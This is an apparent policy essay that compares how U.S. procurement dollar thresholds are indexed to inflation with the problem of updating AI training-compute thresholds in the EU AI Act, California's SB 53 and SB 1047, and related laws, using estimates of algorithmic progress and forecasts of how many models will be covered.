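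A lighter tier of duties for small firms avoids that gap. Small government contractors, for example, must have a code of ethics and disclose crimes, but they don't need a full compliance programme. A lighter tier also makes firms less likely to bunch just below a threshold, because each step up costs less than going from no duties to full duties. The drawbacks are some paperwork for firms that pose no risk and more thresholds for lawyers to dispute.

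Silicon Valley Bank shows how such a tier can fail. The bank's supervisors had information but lacked urgency, and an AI regulator may not even have the information. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model in an emergency, but only developers in the top two tiers would have to register. The licensed evaluators who must refer dangers to the Secretary would work only with the top tier, which the LessWrong post estimates at roughly five companies. The post, written by someone who works with a group called Canary, calls for every frontier developer to register. Registration would cost a laboratory with a $70 million training run almost nothing, and the Secretary would at least know whose models the emergency power covers.

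## Could AI thresholds be updated the way procurement thresholds are?

In 2007 the federal ethics clause applied to contracts worth more than $5 million. The figure is now $7.5 million because a law requires regulators to adjust it for inflation every five years. AI laws have no comparable mechanism for training-compute thresholds, although training compute changes much faster than prices do.

### How procurement thresholds follow prices

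The law, now 41 U.S.C. 1908, dates from 2004. It covers most of the dollar thresholds that Congress has set for federal purchasing, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Statutory acquisition–related dollar thresholds-adjustment for inflation* (2026). The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, adjusts these thresholds using the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, a monthly measure of what urban households pay for goods and services.

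The Council multiplies the old amount by the rise in the index and rounds the result. It rounds thresholds between $1 million and $10 million to the nearest $500,000, and those between $10 million and $100 million to the nearest $5 million. Until 2015, it rounded all thresholds above $1 million to the nearest $500,000, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Inflation adjustment of acquisition-related dollar thresholds*.

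The ethics clause took effect in December 2007, when the index was about 210. Applying the method from that date reproduces every change since.

| Adjustment | Price index | $5 million of 2007 at the new prices | Threshold after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 217.6 | $5.18 million | $5 million |
| 2015 | 236.1 | $5.62 million | $5.5 million |
| 2020 | 258.1 | $6.14 million | $6 million |
| 2025 | 320.8 | $7.64 million | $7.5 million |

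The threshold rose by half in almost 18 years, or about 2.3% a year.

Very little in this process is open to argument. When the FAR Council published its latest proposal in November 2024, it had to estimate the index for the following March, and its estimate was about 1% too high. The final rule used the actual figure for April 2025, and one $15 million limit fell just short of its next increment and stayed the same. Thirty-three people and organisations commented, many of them in support. Even so, the new figures did not take effect until October 2025, ten months after the proposal.

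The new figures also apply to contracts already under way. Suppose a company won a large federal contract in 2023, when the threshold for the ethics clause was $6 million. If it hires a subcontractor for $7 million in 2026, it no longer has to include the clause in the subcontract. Because prices nearly always rise, the adjustments relieve firms of duties and rarely impose new ones.

Congress left a few thresholds out of the law, including the one in the Davis-Bacon Act, which makes contractors on federal building work pay at least the prevailing local wage. The Act has applied to contracts above $2,000 since 1935. Consumer prices have risen more than twentyfold since then, so an indexed threshold would now be about $47,000. In 2025, several commenters asked the FAR Council to raise the threshold, and the Council replied that it had no authority to do so. The wage rules now cover small repair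 jobs that would have been well below the threshold in 1935. Congress may be content with this wider coverage, but it never voted for it.

AI laws could adjust their dollar thresholds the way procurement rules do. If California indexed its $500 million revenue threshold and prices kept rising at 2.3% a year, the threshold would reach $560 million after five years, or $550 million with procurement's rounding. Indexing would stop inflation from drawing in smaller companies, but it wouldn't help update the compute threshold.

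### Should a compute threshold rise or fall?

Inflation is a reason to raise procurement thresholds, but legislators could sensibly raise or lower a compute threshold, depending on what they want it to do.

A compute threshold meant to keep covering models with a certain level of ability has to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations must fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years (a factor of 27) and to 4.1 × 10^23 after five (a factor of 243).

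A threshold meant to cover only the few leading developers has to rise as those developers use more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of about four to five times a year over the past decade. At five times a year, the threshold would have to rise by a factor of 125 in three years, to 1.25 × 10^28, and 3,125 in five years, to 3.1 × 10^29.

Both thresholds start at 10^26, but after five years they would differ by a factor of about 760,000. The procurement formula would change a threshold by about 12% over the same period.

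EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, three years ago. At the same rates, the threshold would now have to be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to cover equally capable models. Renting chips for a training run of that size would cost about $260,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the rule would probably cover hundreds of models. To cover only the leading models, the threshold would have to be about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the 10^27 that EconoTimes gives for those models today.

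There are reasonable arguments both for continuing to regulate models that match the best of 2023 and for exempting them. Such models can still do whatever worried legislators in 2023, and more people can now afford to build one. On the other hand, the public has used models of that standard for three years. If they have caused no disaster and defences have improved, a regulator with few staff has more important things to examine.

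### Why nobody can publish the right index

A formula for the falling threshold needs an accepted estimate of how fast training methods improve, but published estimates vary widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of nearly three each year. The 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an older OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown, found slower progress in image recognition, where the compute needed halved every 16 months.

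The table applies these rates to a threshold that starts at 10^26 operations and must keep covering the same ability.

| Compute needed halves every | Improvement per year | Threshold after three years | Threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
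| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

Thresholds updated using the fast and slow ends of Ho and colleagues' range would differ by a factor of about 200 after five years. In procurement, the FAR Council recalculated its figures because of a 1% error in the index.

More research would narrow the range, but some of the difficulty would remain. A statistics office can check the price of the same loaf of bread every month, but to measure progress in training, researchers have to train models with old and new methods and compare what they can do. This is expensive, and leading developers keep their newest methods secret. The result also depends on which ability the researchers choose to compare. Progress can also be sudden: reasoning methods brought a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training around September 2024, and a threshold that fell by a factor of three each year would not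 have kept up.

Growth in training compute is easier to measure, but a threshold that used it to follow the leading models would have missed nearly all of them in 2025. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and rose fivefold each year would have reached 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2025. Most leading models of that period took less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Leaving the threshold unchanged also causes problems. Shortly after California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law's threshold already missed DeepSeek's models. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, these models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1-0528 used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations in pre-training, so California would have to lower its threshold about thirtyfold to cover it.

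### How many models will the present thresholds cover?

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. In April 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Kumar and Manning cite, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train and two had taken more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that these totals will reach 165 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year, so an agency staffed for this year's workload will soon be short of people.

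They first estimated how fast the world's total AI compute would grow. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while an analysis of chip supply and spending suggested 3.4 times. They averaged the two, giving the second figure three times as much weight, and got about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses.

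Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's records from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. In each size range, their simulation drew models at random until it had used up the available compute. They varied their assumptions about growth and about the largest run's share of the total.

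The forecast could be too low or too high. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those that cost more than $1 million to train or have more than a million monthly users, so the true totals are probably higher, especially for models well below the frontier. But the data stop in 2023, before reinforcement learning reduced the need for ever larger training runs, so fewer models may have passed 10^26 than the earlier trend suggests.

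The totals also differ from the number of models that a law covers. They include models released only in China, where EU and American rules would not apply. A company that heavily modifies somebody else's model can also take on duties of its own, but the forecast leaves such companies out. The number of models also doesn't show how many companies a regulator has to deal with. Ten models from one developer may need ten sets of tests but only one safety framework.

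So far, the number of models above the lower threshold seems to be growing roughly as they predicted. Their median implies an average of about 37 new models above 10^25 each year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

### Ways to change the number

The main options differ in who chooses the new number and how soon it can take effect.

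| Method | Who chooses the new number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody, once the formula is law | Procurement thresholds, and the Digital Services Act's tenth of the EU population |
| Fraction of the largest training run | In effect, whichever company trains the largest model | None in force, but Kumar and Manning modelled one |
| Agency rules | Officials | South Korea's decree, and California's vetoed SB 1047 |
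| Delegated act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | The EU's 10^25 FLOP |
| Advice to a legislature | Legislators | California's SB 53 |
| Expiry date | Legislators or an agency, before a deadline | The 10^26 figure in SB 1047 |

The Digital Services Act shows that a formula for updating thresholds can work outside procurement. Its threshold represents a tenth of the EU population, so population is the obvious index. Nobody has given a reason for setting compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations that suggests an index as clearly.

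A threshold tied to the largest training run needs no estimate of progress. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, with a range of 6 to 35.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays steady because the size of the runs grows in proportion to total training compute. Suppose the largest run uses a fifth of all training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it are on average a third of its size. If those models together use 90% of the compute, there is room for about 13 of them, however large the total becomes.

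If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run so far, one company's decision could change every other developer's duties. With a largest run of 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be covered. If a rival then trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the smaller model would be exempt. Leading developers also do not publish their totals, so outsiders could not work out the threshold. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish the threshold every January, which would at least keep it fixed for the year.

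### The Commission's power over 10^25

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update the compute threshold more quickly than by passing a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. The Commission holds this power until August 2029, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

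The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the Act's reference to the state of the art and its comparison with the most advanced models are reasons to raise it.

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to doing so. He describes a complaint that the threshold reflects 2023 technology and will soon cover tens more models, which suggests raising it. The Commission began enforcing this part of the Act in August, and as of December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25.

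Developers can contest a classification, which makes the delay less harmful, but only while few of them do. If 50 developers argued in one year that their models were far behind the leaders, officials would have to answer each one separately, even though a single amendment could settle the matter.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is easier to change because it appears only in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without waiting for the Parliament or the Council.

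### What California tried and dropped

SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold. The June 2024 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), kept the figure of 10^26 operations only until 1 January 2027. After that, a new Frontier Model Division would have set one threshold for training a model and another for fine-tuning it, and revised both every year. The division would have had to follow technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to aim the thresholds at the models most likely to enable critical harm. A five-member board, with seats for the AI industry, universities and the open-source community, would have overseen the division.

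Only the legislature, not the division, could change the bill's other test, a compute cost of more than $100 million. The committee's analysis cited this threshold as proof that the bill would not burden smaller developers.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of compute halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10^26, and the division could not have covered a smaller training run, however dangerous the model was. In practice, the division could have raised the threshold but could hardly have lowered it. The cost test would have helped keep coverage on the biggest spenders, but it would also have stopped the division from responding if somebody found a way to build an equally dangerous model for $50 million.

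An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The attorney general could update the definition of a large developer by issuing rules, so that the bill would stay "responsive to technological advancements". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power in September 2025 among the changes made to address opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

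The state's Department of Technology now advises the legislature on the law's definitions instead. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a first deadline of 1 January 2027 and another every January until 2039.

SB 53's sponsors wanted to carry out the advice of the California study on frontier AI, which Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* sums up as favouring "flexibility over rigidity". But the law is fairly rigid about updating its thresholds. California's legislature could already amend the law without the yearly report, which adds only evidence and a regular occasion to consider that evidence.

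It will also be slow. Legislators returned to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, so they should have the first report early in the new session. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the rates used above, training runs would be five times larger than when the department reported, and methods would be three times more efficient. New York and Illinois would still have the old definitions unless their legislatures also amended them.

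Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* offers a reason to accept some delay, because acting too early can lock in a poor policy, although waiting can leave the public exposed. It predicts that California's first decisions on scope will shape the state's approach for years, so the evidence that SB 53 produces should inform the review of the threshold. For instance, if developers just below the revenue line keep reporting serious incidents, that would give the department a much better reason to recommend a lower line than any estimate of algorithmic progress would.

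### Speed, notice and lobbying

A law could force a decision by providing that its compute threshold lapses after three years unless legislators renew or replace it. If the duties lapse along with the threshold, opponents of the law can end them just by blocking a vote. If the threshold instead drops to a lower default, the largest developers have a reason to help agree on a new one. SB 1047 took neither approach and provided for the agency's figure to replace the original.

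Developers need some notice of changes because they plan large training runs months ahead. A simple solution is to apply the threshold that was in force when pre-training began. SB 1047 took a similar approach in its cost test, which used the price of compute at the start of training.

Lowering an AI threshold can bring in models that have already been released, a problem procurement officials seldom face. Suppose California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, and a company had released an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 a year earlier. The company could still publish a report on the model, but it could not recall the copies or protect them from theft. A lower threshold would mostly have to apply to later releases, and newly covered companies would need a few months to prepare.

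Agencies can act faster than legislatures, but only as far as the law allows. An official who lowered a threshold a hundredfold under an instruction to reflect "technological developments" could expect to be sued. The instruction would be less open to challenge if it stated whether the threshold was meant to cover a fixed level of ability or the current leaders, since that determines whether it should rise or fall. Executive orders are faster still, but they are as easy to undo as to issue, and President Biden's thresholds lasted only 15 months.

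Lobbyists can try to influence a threshold under any procedure. With a formula, they have one chance, when legislators write it. An agency that revises the number every year gives them a new chance each time, usually with less press coverage than a legislative vote would attract. The SB 53 negotiations suggest that industry groups nonetheless feared the agency more than the legislature, perhaps because officials with a legal duty to update a threshold are harder to delay than a legislature with other business.

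Pressure to change the threshold is also likely to come mainly from companies that want it raised, because a fixed threshold covers more of them as training runs grow. Officials who respond only to complaints will therefore hear much more about harmless models the threshold covers than about dangerous ones it misses.
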